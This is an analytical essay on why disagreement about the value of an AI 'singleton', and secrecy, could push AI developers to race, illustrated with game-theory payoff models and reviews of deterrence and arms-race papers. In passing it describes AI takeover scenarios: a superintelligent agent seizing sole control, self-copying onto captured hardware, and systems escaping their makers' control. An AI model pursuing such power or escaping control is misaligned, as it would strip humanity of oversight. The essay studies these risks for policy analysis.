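# How Disagreement About a Singleton, and Secrecy, Strengthen the Incentive to Race in AI

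## What does the argument say, and what terms does it need?

Companies and governments in several countries are competing to build AI systems more capable than people at most intellectual work. Some writers think that a developer far enough ahead could use its lead to take and keep control of everything. Others think that nobody could, or that trying would do the developer more harm than good. One argument holds that this disagreement itself strengthens the incentive to race. If even one developer believes it would benefit from taking sole control, its rivals have a reason to speed up too, because they stand to lose everything if it succeeds. This is true even if they think it is mistaken and would prefer a world in which several powers coexist and trade. If developers can work in secret, a rival that sees only modest competitors still has reason to worry, because a more dangerous one may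 be hidden.

The argument comes from *Paths to singleton*, an essay Ben Hoffman (2016) published on his own website. It takes up three paragraphs near the end of a long outline, which he wrote to explain why people who discuss an "AI takeoff" (the period in which AI systems pass human ability and keep improving) so often talk past one another. He attributes their disagreements to different unstated models of the world. He offers no empirical evidence, sets aside questions of AI safety and describes the part that contains the argument as a loose sketch. He assumes that AI agents smarter than humans will eventually exist, and that any agent with goals will try to gather resources and remove threats to those goals. The actors in his argument are AI projects. A *project* can be any company, state or group that builds advanced AI and can choose how hard to race.

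### Three levels of foresight

Hoffman runs through the takeoff three times, and each time he gives the participants more awareness of what is going on.

At the first level, no project plans ahead. Each does whatever increases its power fastest in the short run, whether that means selling its algorithms or keeping them secret. One project may still end up in sole control, but only as a by-product of pursuing growth. For example, the leader may find that its AI earns the most by improving itself, and so pull away from the rest. Strong agents today mostly don't seize everything from weak ones, because conquest takes a lot of resources and destroys much of what the victor wanted. Often the loser's most valuable asset is their own skill. An AI that could copy itself onto captured hardware might face neither obstacle.

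At the second level, a project looks ahead but assumes that everyone else still follows short-run incentives. If it expects somebody to gain sole control by default, it may sabotage the leader, spy on it, win it over or try to gain control first. If sole control would take an extraordinary up-front investment and would repay it, the project invests. If sole control would not be worth the investment, it does nothing special. So a project may already try to pre-empt rivals at this level, though only rivals it assumes have no long-range plan.

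At the third level, a project considering the big investment realises that others may be considering it too. The alternative to winning is now getting nothing, rather than a tolerable position among trading partners. Hoffman suggests that the result may be a race in which every project puts all its resources into being first.

He thinks disagreement and secrecy are each likely to intensify that race. On disagreement, he argues that if even one project believes sole control would be profitable, all the others have an incentive to invest in winning, in self-defence. He says this holds even if all the others think the first project is too optimistic and the prize isn't worth the resources it would take. On secrecy, he argues that where it is possible, projects must worry about both the most ambitious rival they can see and "the most ambitious project they do not know about".

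Neither claim makes sense at a lower level. At Hoffman's second level, a project convinced that sole control is not worthwhile carries on as usual. At the third, the same project with the same opinion has a reason to race, because it has noticed what somebody else believes. Fear of a hidden project likewise requires the thought that others might be making plans. An *optimist* is a project that believes an attempt at sole control would be worthwhile even if nobody else were trying, and a *sceptic* is one that believes such an unopposed attempt would not be. *Defensive racing* is racing only because a rival is racing or may be. The first claim is that one optimist gives sceptics a motive for defensive racing.

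Other forces can outweigh this motive. In the same part of the essay, Hoffman lists several: projects might unite against a front-runner if they spot it early enough, pool their algorithmic insights, agree on a compromise set of goals, or accept common regulation.

### What the winner would win

Hoffman calls sole control a *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it much more broadly. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself once enough people had adopted it. In an earlier mailing-list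 message, Bostrom (1998) said that a singleton need not have one mind and could contain many independent ones. He thinks all these forms of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and he lists avoiding dangerous arms races first among those problems.

Bostrom's paper presents a singleton as, among other things, a possible solution to arms races, while in Hoffman's essay the prospect of gaining one starts an arms race. Hoffman defines the term more narrowly, as one superintelligent agent that controls everything. Bostrom allows for that case too, and describes an agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and then stops everyone else from catching up, but he treats this as one route to a singleton among many.

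Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, raised this issue in a comment on the essay. He would count "cooperative singletons", in which actors with originally distinct goals cooperate so thoroughly that the world acts as one, and he asked whether Hoffman did too. Hoffman conceded that the line between singletons and other outcomes is blurry and called this a major weakness of any attempt to divide the possibilities cleanly. His example of a borderline case was an agreement among most AIs to build an oversight system that could take over any of them at will but did nothing except enforce the agreement.

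The race argument depends on the narrow sense of "singleton": a single agent or decision-making body that has lasting control over everything that matters, that no rival can challenge, and that shuts the losers out. The argument needs this sense because nobody has to defend itself against an arrangement in which it keeps a say.

The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, a lasting state in which several agents each keep some power and can trade with one another. Today's world also has several powers, but Hoffman calls it potentially unstable because a multipolar world can turn into a singleton. He assumes that the reverse hardly ever happens, because an established singleton would have the motive and the means to suppress challengers. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, given good enough surveillance and other security technology. The permanence is part of what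 makes losing so frightening, since a losing project couldn't try again the next year as it could in an ordinary market.

A *decisive strategic advantage* falls between being ahead and being in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, follow Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in defining it as a technological and general superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could impose a singleton but might choose not to. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about the book, argued over whether the United States held such an advantage while it alone had atomic bombs. One thought that it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities and had refrained. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would not have collapsed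 over a few more cities.

Such an advantage is relative to what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", for what artificial superintelligence might give one state over states without it. They add that the superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, and that other states could keep pace if capabilities improved only gradually. Even an overwhelming lead over other states may not make a state a singleton, because on Bostrom's definition a singleton must also withstand internal threats. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the winner could stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force, but notes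 that the winner might be unable to keep its own state stable.

### Arms races and technology races

Hoffman puts his argument under the heading "AI arms race", the usual but slightly misleading label. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace found that military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, whereas in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. The standard examples are the Anglo-German naval build-up before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. In an *arms race* of this kind, the rivals accumulate weapons they already know how to make, and can do so indefinitely.

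A *technology race* is a contest to be first to something new, so it needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this by saying that there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think a decisive strategic advantage is the only clear candidate for a finish line in AI. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, defines an "AI arms race" as several parties trying to be the first to develop machine intelligence. That "arms race" and Hoffman's are both technology races in this sense.

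Whether the finish line exists is itself in dispute. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, say that it does not. Military AI, they argue, is an open-ended accumulation of capabilities that leak quickly from one country to another, and the only way to win in any lasting sense would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research or by a threat strong enough to force it into submission. They mean this as a reason to drop the word "race". It is also a fair description of what Hoffman's optimist has in mind. (The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge, objects to the label on another ground, that it may bring about the contest it describes.)

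### Best response, equilibrium and private information

The argument that follows from Hoffman's claims relies mainly on three terms from game theory, which a seated concert can illustrate. While everyone sits, everyone sees the stage reasonably well. Standing up gives a slightly better view but tires the legs, and most people don't think it's worth it. But once the row in front stands, anyone still sitting sees only backs.

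A *best response* is the choice that serves a person best given what the others do. For most of the audience at the concert, the best response is to sit if the row in front sits and to stand if it stands. In an *equilibrium*, everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing course alone. If everyone has these preferences, the only equilibrium is that all sit, because the front row has nobody to see over and each row behind can then sit too. If the front row is full of people who will stand no matter what, the only equilibrium is that all stand, although most of the audience would prefer that everybody sat. *Private information* is something a person knows about himself that the others don't. For example, someone near the front may be determined to stand all evening, and the people behind can't tell until he gets up.

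The determined fan would stand whatever anyone else did, so standing is his *dominant strategy*. Discussions of AI races often assume that everyone is like him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the pro-racing view, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then better for each side whatever the other does, and this depends only on the order of the numbers. These payoffs don't fit a sceptic in Hoffman's sense, who would rather not race if the other side doesn't. Whether he should race against a racer depends on how bad losing would be for him.

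### Three meanings of "feasible"

Hoffman describes his first claim as being about differences of opinion on the "feasibility" of a singleton, a word that covers at least three separate beliefs: that a singleton is possible, that an attempt to create one would succeed, or that an attempt would be worth the sacrifices it required. Political philosophers have had the same trouble with policies such as a basic income. Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* sorts rival accounts of feasibility into several groups, including those based on possibility, on the likelihood of success (for some authors, success if one tries) and on the sacrifices required. Southwood rejects them all in favour of his own account, but the distinctions are useful even if he is right.

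Hoffman himself switches between the three senses. Under the heading "Singleton infeasible" he describes a case in which a singleton is merely less profitable than self-investment and trade. Cotton-Barratt pointed out a further ambiguity in the essay's claim that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, since slower paths also matter if nobody takes the fastest one or somebody blocks it. Hoffman admitted that he had used "feasible" to cover too much.

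Some notation, which isn't in the essay, helps distinguish the beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that an unopposed attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from controlling a singleton over living in a multipolar world, and *C* the cost of trying, which the project pays whether it succeeds or not. Someone who thinks a singleton is impossible sets *p* at zero, and someone who expects an attempt to succeed sets it high. An attempt is worth its cost when *pG* > *C*, so the decision to try depends on *G* and *C* as well as *p*. A project that gives itself a 10 percent chance of success should try if it puts *G* at 20*C*, since *pG* is then 2*C*. A project that is 90 percent sure of success should not try if it puts *G* at *C* or less. Two projects can agree on every technical question and still disagree about whether to try, because one would be content with a share of the world and the other would not.

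Real sceptics tend to hold several of these beliefs at once. Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI do not last and that even very advanced systems might fail to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Both are doubts about *p*. They also call a pre-emptive attack on a peaceful competitor a geopolitical catastrophe, which is a judgement about cost. Hoffman's first claim concerns only the doubt about cost. His sceptics think the gain does not justify the expenditure, and they can think so while believing that the optimist might well succeed.

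## Why would a project race for a prize it thinks is not worth the cost?

A sceptic of this kind would race to avoid a loss. For this reasoning to hold, some rival must be ready to try for sole control, and the sceptic must think the rival has a real chance of succeeding. The sceptic must also expect to do far worse under the rival's singleton than in a multipolar world, and Hoffman assumes that it would be left with nothing. *Paths to singleton* leaves two further premises unstated. Racing must improve the sceptic's prospects by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and the sceptic must have no other way to protect itself with fewer drawbacks.

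### The sceptic's arithmetic

A small model with made-up numbers, which is not Hoffman's own, shows how these premises fit together. Two projects each decide whether to race. Let *S* be the value to a project of controlling a singleton, *M* the value of the multipolar outcome, and 0 the value of losing to a rival's singleton. A project that races pays *C*. Racing, by one project or both, produces a singleton with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the multipolar world as it was. If both race and a singleton results, each project has some chance *w* of being the one that controls it. (In the earlier notation for the meanings of "feasible", *q* does the work of *p*, and *S* − *M* is *G*.)

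A project that races alone gets *S* instead of *M* with probability *q*, so racing alone is worthwhile if *q*(*S* − *M*) > *C*. If the rival is already racing, a project that stays out gets nothing whenever a singleton results. If it joins in, it gets *S* in a fraction *w* of those cases, so racing in reply is worthwhile if *qwS* > *C*. *M* doesn't appear in the second condition because the rival has already put the multipolar outcome at risk, and the sceptic can't remove that risk by staying out.

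Now set *S* at 100, *M* at 70, *w* at one half and *q* at 0.8. The sceptic and the optimist agree on all of these and differ only about the cost, which the sceptic puts at 35 and the optimist at 20. Each project then expects the following:

| | If the rival stays out | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either project stays out | 70 | 14 |
| The sceptic races (*C* = 35) | 59 | 19 |
| The optimist races (*C* = 20) | 74 | 34 |

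The sceptic loses 11 by racing alone but gains 5 by racing if the optimist races. The optimist gains 4 by racing if the sceptic doesn't and 20 if the sceptic does, so it races either way. The sceptic's best response is to race too, which leaves it with 19 instead of the 70 it would have had if neither had raced. This holds even if the sceptic is certain that the optimist is wrong about the cost, because the optimist will still act on its own estimate.

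The presence of an optimist isn't always enough to start a race. At Hoffman's third level of foresight, the optimist anticipates its rivals too. If it expects the sceptic to follow, starting a race would reduce its own 70 to 34, which ought to deter it. This deterrence fails if the optimist expects to finish before anyone can respond, if it can start in secret, or if both projects have to commit themselves before seeing what the other does.

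Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, draws the same distinction for proposals that the United States should race to build an AI that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. One claim is that the country could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment. Another is that racing remains its best option after China and others have reacted. An investment that looks worthwhile in isolation may not be worthwhile once they react.

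### Who has something to defend?

In the example, a project races defensively if its cost lies between 24, the most that racing alone is worth, and 40, the most that racing in reply is worth. Below 24 it is an optimist, and above 40 it never races. This range exists only if *M* exceeds (1 − *w*)*S*. With even odds of winning, the multipolar world must be worth more than half as much as controlling the singleton. If it is worth only 40, racing alone is worth 48 before costs and racing in reply is worth 40, so any project willing to race in reply would have raced anyway. Defensive racers are therefore projects that were doing well in the multipolar world.

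The sceptic also needs good enough odds. At a cost of 35, it joins only if it puts its chance of winning a contested race above about 44 percent. That limits Hoffman's claim that one optimist gives *all* the other projects an incentive to invest. If the example had a second sceptic and all three projects had equal chances, one sceptic would join the optimist, but the other would stay out because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth only about 27 to it, less than the cost of 35.

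The assumption that losing is worth zero is also questionable. If the sceptic expected a tolerable life worth *L* under the rival's singleton, it would race only if *qw*(*S* − *L*) > *C*. In the example, it stops racing once *L* passes 12.5, an eighth of the value of winning. An optimist who could credibly promise the losers that much would remove the sceptic's motive to race, but a promise is hard to believe when nobody can later challenge the agent who made it.

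Another assumption in the model is that a singleton is equally likely with one racer or two. If each racer instead has an independent 80 percent chance of producing one, the chance with two racers is 96 percent. The sceptic's gain from joining then falls from 5 to 1.8, because joining makes the outcome it prefers, a world without a singleton, less likely. If a close race tends to leave nobody with a decisive lead, and the chance of a singleton drops to 60 percent, the sceptic's gain rises to 9, and it races partly to prevent a singleton.

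### Unprofitable, unlikely and impossible

Each project makes this calculation with its own estimate of *q*. A sceptic that thinks a singleton is impossible sets *q* at zero. It believes the optimist's attempt wastes only the optimist's money, and that racing in response would cost *C* and gain nothing.

A sceptic who thinks a singleton is unlikely but not impossible falls in between. At *q* = 0.1, racing alone is worth 3 and racing in reply is worth 5, so the sceptic races defensively only if racing costs between 3 and 5. If racing costs 20, the sceptic will race in reply only if it puts *q* above 0.4. The claim therefore works well when projects disagree about whether a singleton would be worth creating, and gets weaker as the disagreement shifts to whether anyone could create one.

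A project can doubt *q* without doubting AI. To produce a singleton, it has to build the system first and then turn its lead into lasting control, and Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, thinks advocates of racing have no plan for the second step. Suppose the United States builds the system a year or two before China. It could try to cripple Chinese AI projects by hacking, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, buy China off with a share of the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China catches up. Gwern wants advocates to say which they have in mind and why a government would actually do it.

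Mateusz adds that being stronger is often not enough to impose one's will. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island have stone-age tools and still repel every outsider who tries to make contact. The island is weak evidence, as is partly conceded in the post. Industrial countries gain nothing by subduing it and are willing to do very little moral wrong to achieve that, while a project with everything at stake might be willing to do much more.

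A project persuaded by all this may still keep pace with a rival to protect its position in a multipolar world. The model holds the value of that world fixed, but a project's share of it surely depends on its strength. If falling behind would cut that share from 70 to 50, keeping up is worth 20 even at *q* = 0. Mateusz expects a stand-off like the Cold War, with proxy wars and AI-enhanced arsenals, if both powers chase a decisive advantage that turns out to be out of reach. Such a traditional arms race would not require anyone to believe in a singleton.

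### Stopping the optimist instead

So far the sceptic has had two options, racing and staying out, but it may have better ones.

The sceptic could join other projects in suppressing the front-runner, either to keep the multipolar world or in the hope of building its own singleton later. In the example, racing in reply leaves the sceptic with 19, whereas successful suppression would restore its 70, minus the cost of suppression. If that cost is 10, suppression beats racing when its chance of working exceeds about 27 percent. But Hoffman thinks suppression could backfire. If the suppressors block the fastest route to a singleton, the next fastest may be harder to detect, and a failed attempt may make the target rush ahead and neglect safety.

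Sceptics could also pool their algorithmic insights, which Hoffman thinks could let them advance faster than projects outside the arrangement. They could prevent a race among themselves by enforcing the sharing and regulating one another's other resources. In the example of the optimist and two sceptics, if both sceptics race separately, each expects less than 6, which is worse than staying out. If they merge, split the cost of 35, match the optimist's chances and agree to restore the multipolar world should they win, each expects 24.5. The agreement is the weak point, because once they have won, the money is already spent and a singleton is worth 100, against 70 for a multipolar world. Any member able to take control then has the same motive as the optimist, since its only objection was to the cost.

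Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states maintain a standing threat of preventive sabotage against any rival that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes and wider hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by insisting on the scheme's premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

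If the threat works, nobody has to race in self-defence. The optimist in the example races alone only if it puts its chance of a singleton above two thirds, so a threat that cuts the chance from 80 to 60 percent keeps it from racing. But this depends on the prize being modest. If controlling a singleton were worth 500 rather than 100, the saboteurs would have to push the optimist's chance below 5 percent.

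*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes much the same objection in terms of deterrence theory. Sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other and both continue more slowly, though this is a small sample, as the essay acknowledges. The prospect of a delay won't stop a state that expects its project to bring it world dominance. To deter such a state, its rival would have to threaten things besides AI projects, at a much higher risk of war.

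MIRI also doubts that anyone could draw the line that triggers an attack. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be noticeable. MIRI replies that this is already very late, that it might go faster, and that AI takes over research gradually, so there is no obvious moment when the line is crossed. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. It does grant that MAIM has the advantage that leaders are often averse to risk, and may refuse a gamble that would probably lose them a huge investment even if the expected value favours it.

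AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on what happens when states misread each other. A state might see a rival buy chips for ordinary cloud computing, mistake this for the start of a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new algorithm and respond too late. Each side might then strike first because it expects to be struck. A sceptic that relies on sabotage avoids the expense of racing, but it needs to know far more about its rival than a racer does, since a racer can just go as fast as possible.

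### Dropping out

The best choice for some projects is to do nothing. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as an *all-pay contest*, in which every team pays for its effort but only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning rises with its own spending and falls with its rival's. Each team tries to maximize that chance without expecting to lose money.

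These assumptions imply that each team has a ceiling, and it cannot break even once the two teams' combined spending passes it. The ceiling equals *a*/*c* − *b*, where *a* is the team's best possible chance of success, *c* is its cost per unit of effort (with the prize worth 1) and *b* measures how hard it finds the research. Suppose the stronger team's ceiling is 7 and the weaker team's is 5. If the stronger team spends 7, the weaker team cannot break even by spending anything, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri extend the result to any number of teams and find that only the most competitive enter.

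If the leader wants profit rather than the best possible chance of winning, it holds back and no longer deters the follower. With *a* at 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, and with *c* at 0.1 and *b* at 1 for both, the ceilings are again 7 and 5, but the leader now spends 1.5 and the follower enters with 3.5.

This result seems to count against Hoffman, whose optimist is supposed to draw others in, but it comes from a contest in which nobody has anything to defend. A team gets 0 whether it loses or no race takes place. This amounts to setting *M* at zero, which rules out defensive racing. The contest describes companies chasing a new market better than it describes powers afraid of subjugation. Among such powers, dropping out is the best response only for projects too far behind to matter.

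Naudé and Dimitri also find that teams invest more when there is a second prize for work that falls short of the dominant system. This is consistent with the earlier result that a softer defeat weakens the motive to race. The second prize goes only to teams that have entered and spent money, so it rewards entry, whereas a tolerable life under the winner's singleton would go to everyone, including those who never raced.

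### Mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would do best not to race, and that each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. They accept the assumptions of those who favor racing, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Even so, they say, a race would be extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat every army would be deadly if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in command could overpower their own government.

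They conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*. Each side would rather race if the other races but, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, would rather hold back if the other holds back. In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For their argument to work, a lone racer must get 2 and the state it leaves behind must get 0. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think an agreement could survive with imperfect verification.

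Arms control is nevertheless rare. Katzke and Futerman take their explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that matter to a state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work, chiefly because of its enormous data centres, and no country's economy would depend on it yet. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

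In the payoff model, as in Katzke and Futerman's account, two sceptics are in a trust dilemma. Each does better by staying out if the other stays out (70 against 59) and by racing if the other races (19 against 14). If one of them is replaced by an optimist, trust no longer helps, because the remaining sceptic would be right to expect a race. Katzke and Futerman's answer is in effect that an optimist who counted the dangers properly would stop being one. But in one of their own examples, a state counts the dangers and still goes ahead. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, because it considers the 10 percent risk the smaller one.

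The danger of losing control can deter projects from starting a race without deterring them from joining one. Suppose that whoever creates the singleton has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, in which case everybody gets 0. The prize is then worth 90 on average. The optimist used to gain 4 by racing alone and would now lose 4, so it becomes a sceptic. But the original sceptic, facing a rival that is already racing, still gains 1 by joining in. Staying out wouldn't protect it, because the rival's system could escape control just as easily.

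Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar asymmetry in a more elaborate model, published as a preprint. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A racer gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. A pausing state takes every precaution and may still win, though more slowly. The main variable is how bad the catastrophe would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Depending on this cost and on how far one state leads, the states find themselves in one of four "strategic worlds":

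- In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In *Trust*, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the states need confidence in each other to reach the better one.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

By their formulas, Preemption ends at a cost of about 1.6 for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. Above that, a state pauses if its rival does, but it pauses against a racing rival only if the cost exceeds about 8.9. If winning matters less, so that the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty in the original case lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would win.

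Laggards behave quite differently in this model than in the payoff model or Naudé and Dimitri's contest. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state with only a 12 percent chance of winning at equal speed races anyway, even though the leader has paused. Racing in this model uses no money but adds to the risk of catastrophe for both states, so weakness is no reason to drop out. Real projects both spend money and add risk, and a laggard's behavior would depend on which matters more to it.

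Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards the conditions under which pausing makes sense, because people increasingly see loss of control as a grave danger. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023. These are signs of concern, but a government can sign a declaration without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

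Their model also leaves out two things that matter to Hoffman's sceptic. One of the two states still wins after a pause, so pausing doesn't preserve a world of several powers, and the model understates how attractive restraint is to anyone content to share. The model also assumes that both states put the same cost on losing control. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about that cost to later work, but their formulas already cover a simple case, because each threshold depends only on a state's own estimate. Suppose two equally capable states play the original winner-takes-all contest, and one puts the cost at 1 and the other at 5. The first races whatever happens. The second would have paused alongside a like-minded rival, but it races too, because 5 is well below the threshold of 8.9.

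## How can a small chance of one determined rival set cautious ones racing?

In the examples so far, each project knew what its rival stood to gain. Real projects have to guess, and two sceptics may race each other only because neither can be sure that the other isn't an optimist. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot at, and so either may fire first.

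Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned Schelling's story into a model of two countries deciding whether to arm. They found that an arms race can be certain even when each country thinks the other is extremely unlikely to want one.

### Two players with private costs

Two players decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that builds pays a cost *c*, and gains μ from having the better arsenal if its rival doesn't build. A player that doesn't build while its rival does loses *d*.

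| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Player does not build | −*d* | 0 |

Both players know μ and *d*, but each player's cost is private information. The cost may include moral reluctance, or the other things a leader would rather do with the money. Each player knows only how likely each value of its rival's cost is, and *F*(*c*) is the probability that the cost is *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the highest possible cost is below *d*, so each player would rather build than be the only one without the weapon.

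A player whose cost is below μ is a dominant-strategy type: it builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other player prefers that neither side build. In a race for a singleton, the dominant-strategy type corresponds to the optimist, and the others are sceptics willing to race in self-defence.

If a player thinks its rival will build with probability *r*, it should build when

*c* ≤ (1 − *r*)μ + *rd*.

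The right-hand side is the value of building, which is μ if the rival stays unarmed and avoiding the loss *d* if the rival arms. In the earlier payoff example, these values were 24 against an idle rival and 40 against a racing one. There is therefore always a cut-off below which players build and above which they refrain. The cut-off rises as the rival becomes more likely to build.

### How the fear spreads

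As an illustration, suppose that *d* is 10, μ is 0.1, and a player's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The dominant-strategy types are those with costs below 0.1, which make up 1.25 percent of all types.

A player with a cost of 0.2 would rather nobody built. But it faces a 1.25 percent chance of losing 10, and avoiding that is worth 0.125. Together with the probable gain of 0.1 from being ahead, building is worth about 0.22, so this player and everyone else with a cost up to 0.22 build. These players make up 2.8 percent of types, so a player with a cost of 0.3 now faces a 2.8 percent chance of losing 10, and it builds too.

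| Round | Cut-off | Share of types that build |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 7.1% |
| 6 | 1.45 | 18% |
| 10 | 3.97 | 50% |
| 13 | 7.90 | 99% |
| 14 | above 8 | 100% |

After fourteen rounds every type builds. A player with a cost of 7.9 builds because it has worked out that its rival is certain to, even though that cost is 79 times what the better arsenal would be worth to it. Making dominant-strategy types rarer only delays this result. If μ is 0.001, they are one type in 8,000, and the cut-off passes 8 after 34 rounds.

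The rounds are steps of reasoning, and a player can go through all of them before anybody has built anything. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that such spirals depend on leaders failing to understand them, but the players in Baliga and Sjöström's game arm because they understand the spiral perfectly. Real governments and companies may not reason that far, which is a reason to be careful in applying the result to them. A player that thinks only three rounds ahead, and expects its rival to do the same, builds only if its cost is below 0.57.

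### What stops it

The spread reaches everyone if *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the *multiplier condition*. Suppose a player with cost *c* expects every type with a lower cost to build. The chance of meeting one of them is *F*(*c*), so building saves an expected loss of *F*(*c*)*d*. If that is at least *c*, this player builds too, and so does the player with the next higher cost. With *d* at 10, the condition requires at least 10 percent of types to have costs of 1 or less, at least 20 percent to have costs of 2 or less, and so on. In the example the figures are 12.5 and 25 percent, so the spread reaches every type.

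Suppose instead that low costs are rarer and *F*(*c*) is (*c*/8)², so only 1.6 percent of types have costs of 1 or less. The cut-off rises only from 0.1 to 0.1016. This isn't quite a fair comparison with the first example, because dominant-strategy types are now only one in 6,400. Raising μ to 0.89 brings them back to 1.25 percent, the same share that led everybody to arm in the first example, but the cut-off still stops at 1.05, with 1.7 percent of types building. The outcomes differ because the first example has more nearly willing types, players who would rather not build but would do so if slightly frightened.

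An arms race is still possible here. A player who is certain that its rival will build prefers to build too, so everyone building is always an equilibrium. In this example, the players reach that equilibrium if each initially believes that its rival is more than about 63 percent likely to build. A crisis might create that belief even when the existence of dominant-strategy types would not.

Racing can spread among sceptics about a singleton only if they differ a good deal and some are close to being optimists. Andrew Kydd's 1997 model has just two kinds of state, greedy ones that want war and security-seekers that want peace. When greedy states are rare enough, the security-seekers have no reason to arm. Similarly, in the numbers used here, if every sceptic had a cost of 4, a 1.25 percent chance of a dominant-strategy rival would make building worth only 0.22 to them.

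Players that would never build also make the others less likely to build. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) allows for costs above *d*, so that some types would rather suffer the loss than build. With costs equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *k*, where *k* is above *d*, the cut-off settles at μ*k*/(*k* − *d* + μ). If *k* is 12 in the example, one type in six never builds, the cut-off is 0.57, and under 5 percent of types build. AI projects that would drop out or accept defeat rather than join an all-out race would likewise make the others less likely to race.

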